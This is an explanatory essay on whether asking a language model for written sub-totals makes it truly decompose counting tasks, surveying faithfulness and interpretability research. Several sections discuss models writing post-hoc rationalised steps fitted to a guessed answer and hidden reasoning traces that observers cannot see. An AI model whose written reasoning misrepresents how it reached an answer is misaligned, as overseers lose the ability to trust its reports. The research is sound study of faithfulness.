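# Whether asking a language model for sub-totals before a total makes it decompose the task

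## What a sub-total prompt asks for, and what counts as decomposition

An aggregation task requires one result that depends on many items, such as the number of complaints in a file, the sum of a column of expenses, or the most common label among a thousand reviews. No single passage contains the answer, so it cannot simply be copied from the text. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for language models, made up of such tasks. A model has to identify the relevant segments of a long text, classify each one, and combine those decisions into an answer. *OOLONG* deliberately uses items that are simple individually, so the difficulty lies in how many there are. Its counting questions would be trivial for anyone who already had a tally of the labels.

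A sub-total prompt tells the model to write down a figure for each part of the input before it gives the total. The advice is familiar from bookkeeping, where a clerk adds up a ledger page by page and then adds the page totals. The clerk's total clearly comes from the page totals, but it is much less clear that a language model's total comes from its sub-totals, because of how the model produces text.

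### How a model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Each such computation is called a forward pass. The sequence goes once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer turns the internal states from the layer below (long lists of numbers, one per token position) into new ones. The software then appends the chosen token and runs the model again. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models count records scattered through long texts, describes the process as a context that grows by one token at a time. If the prompt is 500 tokens long, the first token of the reply depends on those 500, the second on 501 and the third on 502. Each token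 the model writes becomes input to every later pass, just like the user's text.

A single pass through a language model has limited depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a pass through $L$ layers as a circuit of depth $L$, which a longer input makes wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input, so a reply of $T$ tokens puts the information through $T$ passes in sequence. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written text as a form of working memory, and as the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. When a model writes "9", the first layer of the next pass can use that result, which may have needed every layer of the previous pass to compute.

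None of this means the model has to use the 9. A forward pass belongs, according to He and colleagues, to a class of circuits with gates that can count within a single layer, so the architecture does not rule out counting a list in one pass. How well a particular trained model does this has to be tested. A model could still write a sub-total that it did not need.

Later passes draw on both the digit and the internal states that the model computed at that position. Those states can hold information that the text does not show, such as a running total.

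### An invented example

Suppose a shop logs returned goods, one line per return, under a heading for each day. The log has 24 lines, with 7 under Monday, 9 under Tuesday and 8 under Wednesday. A user asks for only the number of returns in the log. The model replies "24" with no text before it, which is a direct answer. Another user asks the model to write each day's count before the total, and the model writes 7, 9, 8, 24.

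Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists of one repeated noun, divided into parts by vertical bars. Their prompt tells the model to count the items in each part, report the counts on lines of the form "part1: [x1]", sum them, and end with "Final answer: [x]". A second version gives the same instructions to count and sum but allows only the final line as output. Only the first version is a sub-total prompt, because it tells the model to write out the sub-totals. It differs from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in that the user, not the model, decides the steps.

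The contents of a useful sub-total depend on the operation. One number per part is enough for a count or a sum, but not for finding the most frequent label. Suppose the shop records a reason for each return, and the reasons split as follows.

| | Damaged | Wrong size | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 24 |

"Damaged" is the most common label on two of the three days, but "wrong size" is the most common overall, by 15 to 9. A prompt that asks only for each day's most common label therefore leaves out the counts needed for the total. The model has to write a count for every label in every part.

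### Two conditions for decomposition

A model decomposes the task if it actually splits the work along the lines that the prompt lays down. Two conditions have to hold.

- **Local dependence.** The model computes each sub-total from its own part of the input. If the shop adds a tenth line under Tuesday, the Tuesday figure should rise to 10 and the other two should stay at 7 and 8.
- **Reliance.** The model computes the total from the sub-totals as written. If someone changes the written 9 to a 12 before the total appears, and leaves the log alone, the total should come out as 27.

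Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the parts of the log, $m_i$ the written sub-total for $x_i$, and $y$ the total. Decomposition means that $m_i = f(x_i)$ and $y = m_1 + m_2 + m_3$, and that the log affects $y$ only through the sub-totals.

A model can print the correct total and still fail the reliance condition, which concerns where the total comes from. If the model ignores the planted 12 and prints 24, its total is correct for the log. But a total that stays at 24 whatever the lines above it contain did not come from those lines, so the model fails.

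Either condition can hold without the other. A model might count each day separately and then take the total straight from the log, which gives local dependence without reliance. Or it might estimate about 24 returns overall, split them evenly into 8, 8 and 8, and add those up. Its total is then correct and relies on the sub-totals, but it hasn't counted the returns for any day. Decomposition also doesn't guarantee a correct total. A model that miscounts Tuesday as 10 and therefore reports 25 instead of 24 has still decomposed the task.

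### Three routes to the same text

The example allows for three causal routes from the log to the printed total.

On the *sub-total route*, the items determine the sub-totals and the sub-totals determine the total. The model adds the lines under Tuesday to get 9, then adds that 9 to the other sub-totals, so both conditions hold. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the general pattern a causal chain and reserves the word "reasoning" for it.

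On the *direct route*, the items determine the total and the sub-totals have no effect on it. After the model has written 7, 9 and 8, all 24 lines of the log are still in the context, and the pass that produces the total can use them as easily as the three figures. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) describes this possibility for reasoning steps in general, where the model writes a step but reaches its answer by an internal path that doesn't use it. The sub-totals may still be genuine counts of their own parts.

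In the *fitted route*, the model guesses the total first and then writes sub-totals that fit it. This is possible because the model has processed the whole log before it writes the first sub-total, and its internal states may by then hold a guess at the total. If the guess is 24 and the model has already written 7 and 9, it writes 8 because that is the remainder. This is usually called *post-hoc rationalisation*, which *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) defines as plausible reasoning generated after the model has settled on its answer. Local dependence fails here. Reliance may or may not hold, since a model that adds up its fitted sub-totals gets the number it first guessed.

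Bao and colleagues use the heading "common cause" for cases in which the instruction affects the answer but the written steps do not, and they call this "explaining" rather than reasoning. For sub-totals, it is useful to distinguish counts that the model estimates but doesn't use in the total from counts that it makes up to fit the total. A user who wants a reliable figure for Tuesday can use only the first kind.

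All three routes can produce the output 7, 9, 8, 24, so a correct total in the requested format does not prove that the model decomposed the task. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for written checklists and grading rubrics. In one of its tasks, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in weighted true-or-false items, then states the grade they imply. The paper writes $X$ for the input, $M$ for the written structure, $Y$ for the decision and $C$ for the fixed rule that turns $M$ into $Y$. A model is self-consistent when $C(\hat{m}) = \hat{y}$, meaning that its decision matches what its own checklist implies. As the paper points out, the model could still have reached $\hat{y}$ by a shortcut from $X$ that happens to agree with the checklist. Likewise, the fact that 7, 9 and 8 add up to 24 is little evidence that the model got 24 by adding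 them.

A total that doesn't match its sub-totals is ambiguous too. If the model prints sub-totals of 7, 9 and 8 and a total of 25, it may have taken the total from the log, or it may have added the three sub-totals incorrectly. Somov and colleagues therefore treat bad arithmetic as a confound.

Real models may use more than one route. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work on models that take a shortcut and follow the written steps in parallel, with the two pathways converging in later layers. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, likewise expect actual behaviour to be "a mixture of reasoning and explaining". Reliance is then a matter of degree. With the planted 12, the same model might print 27 on some logs and 24 on others.

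### Looking inside the model

Researchers can't tell from the printed text which route the model took, so they either edit the text and check whether the total changes, or examine the model's internal states. Three techniques for examining those states are common in work on counting.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a value off a model's internal states. For example, they could collect the states at the last line under Tuesday from many logs and train a probe to recover Tuesday's count. If the probe succeeds on logs it has not seen, the states contain the count. But that count need not be the one that controls the model's answer, as Shan and colleagues caution about their own results.

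Activation patching replaces internal states in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the second while overwriting selected states with the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For the shop, the second log could have 6 returns under Tuesday, for a total of 21. The researcher copies the states at the written Tuesday figure from that run into the original one. If the total drops from 24 to 21 even though the page still shows a 9 for Tuesday, those states carry Tuesday's figure into the total.

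Copying states from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced states are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

Ablation is cruder than patching. The researcher overwrites states with zeros or with an average over many inputs, or switches off a component such as an attention head (a part of a layer through which one position takes in information from others), and checks how the output changes. Zeroing the states at the Tuesday figure removes everything stored there, not only the number, so a wrong total is harder to interpret than a changed total after patching. An unchanged total can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that are normally inactive and take over when a researcher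 disables the usual ones.

### Three views of why the prompt might help

One view is that the model counts each small part, writes down the result, and gets the total by adding the written figures. A second is that writing sub-totals helps for other reasons, such as the extra forward passes or renewed attention to each stretch of the input, whether or not the total depends on the figures. A third is that sub-totals work only when the input is already divided, so the shop's day headings matter as much as the instruction. Someone who holds the third view can fully accept the first, and denies only that asking for sub-totals is enough to make the model work that way.

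## How sub-total prompts differ from chain-of-thought and from separate calls

The shop could get the figures 7, 9, 8 and 24 from a language model in at least four ways. A user could ask the model to think step by step, or ask for each day's count and then the total. A developer could make the model fill in a form with one field per day and a last field for the total, or send each day's lines to the model in a separate call. In most of these arrangements, the model could still get the total straight from the log (the direct route) or derive the sub-totals from a guess at the total (the fitted route).

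### Four arrangements for one log

With a free chain of thought, the model chooses its own steps. It may count by day, since the log has day headings, number all 24 lines in one run, or count the damaged items and the wrong sizes separately and add 9 and 15. It can write anything between the figures, and the whole log stays in its context.

A sub-total prompt specifies which figures the model should write and in what order. Unless the user forbids it, the model can write other text between them, such as a list of Tuesday's lines before the sub-total of 9. The whole log is in the model's context when it writes each figure, so it can still use the fitted route. The model may also fail to follow the prompt, for example by skipping a day or merging two.

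Structured output turns part of the request into a constraint. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields that the reply must contain, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. For the shop these would be "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "total", each a whole number. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break the schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the effect on a token $s$ as

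$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in V]}{Z}$$

where $P(s)$ is the model's own probability for the token, $V$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows at that point, $\mathbf{1}[s \in V]$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and $Z$ is their total probability. Suppose that at the Tuesday field the model gives 60% to "9", 20% to "8" and 20% to the word "nine". The schema rules out the word, so $Z$ is 0.8 and the two digits rise to 75% and 25%. The "9" is three times as likely as the "8", exactly as before. The software has made sure that the field contains a number, but the number need not be a count of Tuesday's lines.

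A schema with only number fields also prevents the model from writing out its working. A model that would have listed Tuesday's lines first has to write Tuesday's sub-total, 9, straight after the field name, so it gives each day's sub-total without any written steps. The developer can allow for those steps by adding a text field before each number.

In the fourth arrangement, a program splits the log at the day headings and sends each part to the model in its own call. The call for Tuesday contains nine lines and the instruction to count them. The lines under Monday and Wednesday can't affect the count, and the model has no overall total to make it match. This enforces local dependence, although the model can still miscount the nine lines.

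The program can then pass the three figures to the model in a last call, or add them itself. If that call leaves out the log, the model cannot count the lines directly, but it may still add wrongly or drop a figure. Only adding in code guarantees that the total follows from the figures. For 7, 9 and 8, the code gives 24, and if someone changes the 9 to a 12, it gives 27.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the steps | Text between the figures | Input in view for each figure | What it guarantees |
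|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | The model | Anything | The whole log | Nothing about the steps |
| Sub-total prompt | The user | Whatever the prompt permits | The whole log | Nothing, since the model may not comply |
| Schema with sub-total fields first | The developer | None, unless the schema has text fields | The whole log | A number in each field, in the set order |
| Separate calls | The developer | Anything within a call | One day | Local dependence, and reliance too if code does the sum |

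A developer can also combine these approaches by having a program read the three day fields from a schema, ignore the model's own total and add the fields itself. This guarantees reliance but not local dependence, because the model could still have chosen the day values to fit a guessed total.

Separate calls can cause errors when the operation is not a plain sum. Suppose the shop needs the number of different customers who returned something. A customer who returned items on Monday and Wednesday appears in two calls, and the program counts her twice if it adds the daily figures. With the whole log in context, the model could detect the repeated name.

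When the model does three small counts in separate calls and code adds them up, the software decomposes the task. Good results from this setup are therefore weak evidence that a sub-total prompt makes a model decompose the task within a single reply.

### From chain-of-thought to separate calls

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, intermediate steps and an answer, and the model continued in the same pattern. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues got similar steps without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

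Zhou and colleagues, also in 2022, proposed least-to-most prompting, which made planning a separate stage. The model uses one prompt to generate sub-questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, and a second to answer them in turn, ending with the original question. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each kind of sub-task its own prompt. The model uses a "decomposer" prompt to write a short program of sub-questions, and a controller sends each one to a handler, which can be another prompt or ordinary code.

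In one test, Khot and colleagues asked GPT-3 to pick the letter at a given position in each of several words and join the letters up. They compared their method, which gives each sub-task its own prompt, with a chain of thought that spelled out the same steps in one continuous text. As the number of words grew, accuracy stayed close to 100% with separate prompts but dropped noticeably with the single-text versions. This is close to a comparison of separate calls with a sub-total prompt, but each separate prompt also had its own worked examples of the sub-task, so the advantage may come from those examples as much as from isolating the sub-tasks.

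Divide-and-conquer prompting is closest to the shop's separate calls. *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having the model split the input into parallel parts of the same kind, answer each in its own call, and merge the answers in a last call. Because the model does the merging, the method does not force the final answer to rely on the partial answers.

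Zhang and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can in principle solve anything that divide-and-conquer prompting can, because the model could write the outputs of all the calls one after another in a single text. What separate calls offer is a shorter context. Each answer directly follows its input instead of coming after all the earlier answers, where a mistake in one can spread to the next. In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, splitting beat every other prompting method at multiplying long integers, but it had no significant advantage at adding them. (They also report gains on fact-checking longer texts.)

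Software developers now often write the breakdown into the prompt. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) used a language model to label the techniques in about 57,500 prompts from Python code in public GitHub repositories. Decomposition spelled out in the prompt made up 10.34% of the technique labels, compared with 0.56% for decomposition left to the model and 12.9% for structured output. These are shares of labels, so they don't show what fraction of prompts contain a breakdown. The decomposition labels also cover any division into sub-tasks, including sub-totals.

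### An experiment with separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three of these approaches directly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They call reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from four sets. One example is a question about whether one band formed before another.

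In the first condition, the model wrote a free chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them one by one in a single context. This resembles a sub-total prompt, except that the model chose the sub-questions. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a fresh context that did not include the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

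| | Free chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its written reasoning to reach the same answer. To test planted mistakes, the researchers had the model corrupt one step, let it continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. The last row averages two kinds of bias. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer.

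Planting mistakes in a model's reasoning tests whether its answer relies on that reasoning. Putting the reasoning into question-and-answer form within one context tripled the share of answers that changed, from 9.6% to 28.7%, and using separate contexts added only about five points more. This favours the idea that a prescribed format makes a model use what it writes. But the truncation score hardly moved with the same change of format, so the evidence for an effect of format alone is mixed.

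The results on bias are more relevant to local dependence. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a free chain of thought, by 29.1 with sub-questions in one context, and by 9.2 with separate contexts. In the shop example, a user might remark that there were probably about 30 returns. In a single context, that remark can push up every daily count. Separate calls prevent this if the program leaves the remark out of their prompts.

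Even with separate contexts, about two thirds of the planted mistakes left the answer unchanged. The last call included the original question, so the model could still answer from what it already knew about the bands. Many questions also had only two options, and a wrong detail in one step need not change which one the model chose. A sum is a stricter test, because any change to one sub-total should change the total. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original context, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Their study covers one model from 2023 and no aggregation task.

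### Field order and the cost of a format

A schema's field order matters because the model writes the fields from first to last. If "total" comes first, the model writes it before any sub-total and so cannot use the written sub-totals to work it out. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses this kind of answer-first template as an adversarial condition in its study of diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right.

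In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names. When Lin added a required reasoning field before the label, accuracy rose from 77% to 98% for GPT-4.1, from 80% to 100% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and from 54% to 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lin did not test the same two fields in reverse order, so the gains show that writing first helps but do not isolate the effect of order. Some of the benefit may come from the extra text alone. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that where JSON constraints improved results under identical prompts, the gain came largely from the model generating more tokens.

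Required formats can also make answers worse, and researchers disagree about how much and why. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. For the six open-weight models (those with publicly downloadable parameters), just asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for blocking tokens that would break the format. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when they were only asked for a format. One of them, Haiku 4.5, did slightly better in JSON than in free text.

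*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports the opposite for the same model. On hard competition mathematics, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with a free chain of thought to 52.5% in JSON. Lee and colleagues asked for a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required many fields, including the known values, the approach, and each step with a check. A prose prompt that asked for the same content without JSON brought Haiku to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the drop. Fan attributes much of the rest to replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the token budget.

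Fan's results suggest that a bare sub-total schema would lower accuracy mainly by leaving the model no room to write out its working. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call (a set of values for a program to use, with no text before it), accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Asking only for valid JSON, with no prescribed fields, gave 51% accuracy, which was not significantly below free chain of thought. Letting models reason freely before filling in the form recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

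Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking invalid tokens can't in itself make a correct answer less likely, provided the constraint permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. Their experiments with eleven open-weight models support this. But a sub-total schema changes the preceding reasoning, because it determines what the model writes before the total. They make no general prediction about constraints of that kind. In their tests, forcing replies to open with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one small model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

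None of these studies asked models to count or add up items in a long list. The safest inference for the shop is that the total should come last, with a text field wherever the model needs to work something out.

### Sub-totals that follow a hidden trace

This comparison applies when the model writes nothing before the first sub-total. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, which the provider often hides. By the time it prints Monday's sub-total of 7, the trace may already contain all the sub-totals (7, 9 and 8) and the total (24), and the model may only be copying them out.

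Lee and colleagues describe a model that first samples a trace $r$ from the prompt, then samples the visible reply $x$ from the prompt and $r$. They found that the requested format had little influence on the trace. Across more than 28,000 pairs of free-form and formatted runs on the same question, the lengths of the two traces correlated at 0.72. At most about 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned formatting. These results are consistent with the model solving the problem first and formatting the answer later, although Lee and colleagues did not test whether the visible steps were copied from the trace. A sub-total prompt may shape the trace more than a request for JSON does, because it specifies what to count as well as how to present it.

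An observer who can't see a model's reasoning trace may miss decomposition that happens there. A model that ignores a 12 planted in its visible reply may still have counted each day and added the counts in the trace. A reply of only "24" looks like a direct answer, but the model may have worked through sub-totals in the trace. An experimenter who compares a sub-total prompt with a total-only prompt on a reasoning model may therefore be comparing two runs with much the same hidden working.

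A visible reasoning field can still help a model that already produces a reasoning trace. In Lin's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting scored 82% without the field and 99% with it. This may be because the model wrote little in its trace for messages of a sentence or two. If so, longer inputs might give a different result.

With a reasoning model, separate calls still ensure that each sub-total depends only on its own lines, because the model sees only Tuesday's lines during Tuesday's call. Summing in code still ensures that the total is computed from the sub-totals, whatever the traces contain. A schema gives weaker assurance than it does for a model without a reasoning trace, because it fixes the order of only the visible fields, and the model may have written the total in its trace before it filled in the Monday field.

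## The view that written sub-totals carry the computation

On this view, the model gets the total by adding the sub-totals it has written. The argument is that models count short stretches well and long ones badly, so adding 7, 9 and 8 should be easier for a model than counting the shop's 24 lines in a single pass. Training that rewards correct answers should then favour using the sub-totals.

### Why a direct total is hard

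Counting a list of $n$ items one by one takes $n$ sequential steps, but a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) argue in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* that a transformer therefore cannot count long lists step by step in its internal states, and that writing the count down removes this limit.

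In one experiment, GPT-4o mini had to count the letter "a" in random strings of "a" and "b", either directly or with written steps, on 1,000 strings per condition. The format of the strings also varied, because neighbouring letters in a plain string usually merge into one token, while quotation marks and commas between the letters make each letter a separate token.

| Letters in the string | Separate letters, direct (%) | Separate letters, written steps (%) | Plain string, direct (%) | Plain string, written steps (%) |
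|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 50.7 | 96.8 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| 20–30 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| 30–40 | 7.9 | 56.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

When the letters were separated, written steps raised accuracy by at least 46 points at every length. In plain strings of more than 20 letters, written steps lowered accuracy, so a written count is of little use when the model can't pick out the items. The model could write a step for every letter, whereas a sub-total prompt asks for only a few figures, so the results support the general mechanism more than they support sub-total prompts.

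### A counter in the internal states

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) investigates where models with 7 to 8 billion parameters get their number when they answer directly. This study, which is separate from the one on lists divided by vertical bars, used lists of one to nine fruit names, such as "apple, apple, apple".

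CountScope, a form of activation patching, was built because existing tools for reading internal states proved too noisy for digits. The researcher runs the model on a list and saves its states at one item, such as the fifth apple. A second, short prompt contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. The researcher replaces the placeholder's states with the saved ones and reads the model's answer. If the model answers 5, the states at the fifth apple carried a 5. Unlike a probe, CountScope uses no trained classifier, and it can only detect a number in a form that the model itself can turn into an answer.

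The states at each item encoded that item's position in the list. Zeroing the states at the last item lowered the probability of the correct count by 0.95 on average. This suggests that the model keeps a running count and that the states at the last item hold the result.

A further experiment tested whether the count continues from its latest value. The researchers copied the states of the last $k$ items of one list over the first $k$ items of another. If the model simply carries on from the copied value, its answer should be

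$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

With a source list of 8, a target list of 5 and two copied items, that gives 11. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues scored such predictions with

$$\mathrm{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(P(\tilde r \mid C^*) - P(\tilde r \mid C')) + (P(r' \mid C') - P(r' \mid C^*))\big]$$

where $C'$ is the target prompt before patching, $C^*$ the same prompt after patching, $\tilde r$ the predicted answer and $r'$ the answer that the model favoured before. A score of 1 means that the patch moved all the probability from the old answer to the predicted one, and a score near 0 means that it had no such effect. When the question came before the list, the language model scored 0.90 with two copied items and 0.71 with three, but only 0.23 with one. When the question came after the list, no score exceeded 0.16. Yet the order of question and list made only a small difference to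 accuracy, so this counter is probably not the only way in which the models arrive at a count.

To find the layers at which counts appear, the researchers copied states only up to a chosen layer and left the model to compute the rest. Small counts were readable from about layer 5, while counts near nine needed states up to about layer 16. The researchers conclude that larger counts need higher layers, and that this may explain why models struggle with long lists. But the experiments stopped at nine items, and on lists of one repeated fruit the two language models were still right more than 90% of the time. So it is an extrapolation to say that the counter loses precision at 30 or 100 items.

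Another finding favours sub-totals. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count encoded at the last apple was 4, whereas a running count of apples would have reached 6. The count had restarted after the oranges. If something similar happens when a log moves from Monday to Tuesday, the count for each day may be easier for the model to produce than the overall total. However, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues did not test lists under headings.

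### Short lists are now easy

The figures for GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and small models have since become much better at counting. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many letters or words were in lists of up to 20 items, with three worked examples and no reasoning before the answer. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96%, and the 9-billion model 100%. The paper suggests that the model reads the count from the position information at the last item, which is consistent with the counter that CountScope found. Asking for sub-totals cannot improve accuracy where the direct answer is already correct.

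These lists require no judgement about what to count, so they are easier than a search for damaged goods in a log of returns. A high score for a "direct" answer can also come from written counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models for a bare number and estimated the list length at which each model's counting breaks down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose anyway, and it hit the length limit in 400 of 460 replies. Under that limit its estimated capacity was 39 to 65 items, roughly the list length at which it began writing prose. With room for 8,192 tokens, the estimate rose to 320 to 424, so the model's long counts depended on the written text.

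### What the theory proves

Mathematical results on transformers are often cited for this view, but they support less of it than the argument from depth suggests. They concern a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines as containing families of threshold circuits (circuits with gates that can count). Each family has one circuit for each input length, and the circuits' width grows at most polynomially with that length while their depth stays bounded. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that write no intermediate tokens tend to place them inside this class.

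A transformer with a fixed number of layers can also count. The usual test case is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity and prove that one layer is not enough. Zhang, Cao and You's argument therefore applies only to models that count by updating a counter item by item. They accept that a transformer with hand-set weights can count in another way, but object that ordinary training doesn't find those weights.

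Results on learning are relevant to that objection. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on the expected error of a transformer that has learned parity. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes a chain of thought. An upper bound limits the error but doesn't predict its actual size, so the contrast makes the advantage of written steps plausible without measuring it in any trained language model.

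Intermediate tokens add power if there are enough of them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T(n)$ tokens can simulate any circuit with $T(n)$ gates, because each written token restarts the depth of the computation from zero. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a state. A transformer cannot do this in one pass unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer that writes only about $\log n$ tokens stays inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

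This is a problem for sub-total prompts like the shop's, which adds three figures however many lines each day contains. For long inputs, a fixed number of figures is even fewer than $\log n$. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for a simplified transformer whose attention heads each pick out a single position, any chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. A prompt that asked for a figure after every ten lines would meet that requirement, because the number of figures would grow in proportion to the number of lines. These theorems give no reason to expect a benefit from a prompt that asks for only three or five figures, so any benefit has to come from how accurately a trained model counts short stretches.

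### The expected gain

Suppose that the model splits a list into $k$ parts, counts each part correctly with probability $p$, and adds the figures correctly with probability $q$. If the errors are independent, the total is right with probability of about

$$p^k q$$

With $p = 0.95$, $k = 5$ and $q = 0.96$, all five counts are correct with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$, and multiplying by 0.96 gives the sub-total route an accuracy of about 0.74. The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters achieved close to 0.95 on lists of up to 20 items, so the example could represent a list of 100 items split into five parts. The sub-total route beats a direct answer with accuracy $d$ when $p^k q > d$, or equivalently when $p > (d/q)^{1/k}$.

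| Accuracy of the direct answer | Accuracy needed on each part ($k = 5$, $q = 0.96$) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

In this example, sub-totals can't improve on a direct accuracy above 0.96, even if every sub-total is correct, because the model adds them incorrectly 4% of the time.

Splitting a list into shorter parts doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Suppose the model misjudges each item independently 1% of the time. It then gets a list of 100 items right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. It gets five lists of 20 all right with probability $(0.99^{20})^5$, which is the same number, and adding the sub-totals can only lower it. Sub-totals help when accuracy falls faster with length than it would at a constant error rate per item. This was the case for GPT-4o mini's direct answers, which were right 50.7% of the time on strings of 10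 to 20 separate letters. At the same error rate per letter, roughly 20% would have been right on strings of 30 to 40, but only 7.9% were.

The formula ignores errors that cancel. If every wrong count is off by one and errors in the two directions are equally likely, cancellation raises the probability of a correct total from 0.74 to about 0.75. If a model tends to count too low, its errors add up instead of cancelling. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting in images, found that models mostly under-count when a picture contains more objects than they can handle. The formula also ignores errors that tend to occur together. A model that misunderstands what counts as a return will get all five parts wrong at once, so with the same average $p$ it will get all five right more often than $p^k$ suggests. If the parts are always either all right or all wrong, the total is right with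 probability $pq$, or about 0.91.

In the same image study, Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse when it wrote the count out. It counted dots reliably up to about 150 when it gave only an answer, but only up to about 80 when it followed a written routine. This is not a clean comparison of written with unwritten counting, because the answer-only replies came with hidden reasoning, a median of 480 tokens overall and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots. Still, the result is a reminder that a model can make mistakes at many points in a long written routine.

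### Arithmetic with written sub-answers

The formula predicts a gain only if the model computes the total from the written figures. The most detailed evidence that models do something like this comes from arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three worked examples showing how to set out the reply. For this problem, the reply restates each equation, gives B = 5, substitutes that value to get A = 1 + 5 and ends with A = 6. B corresponds to a sub-total and A to the total.

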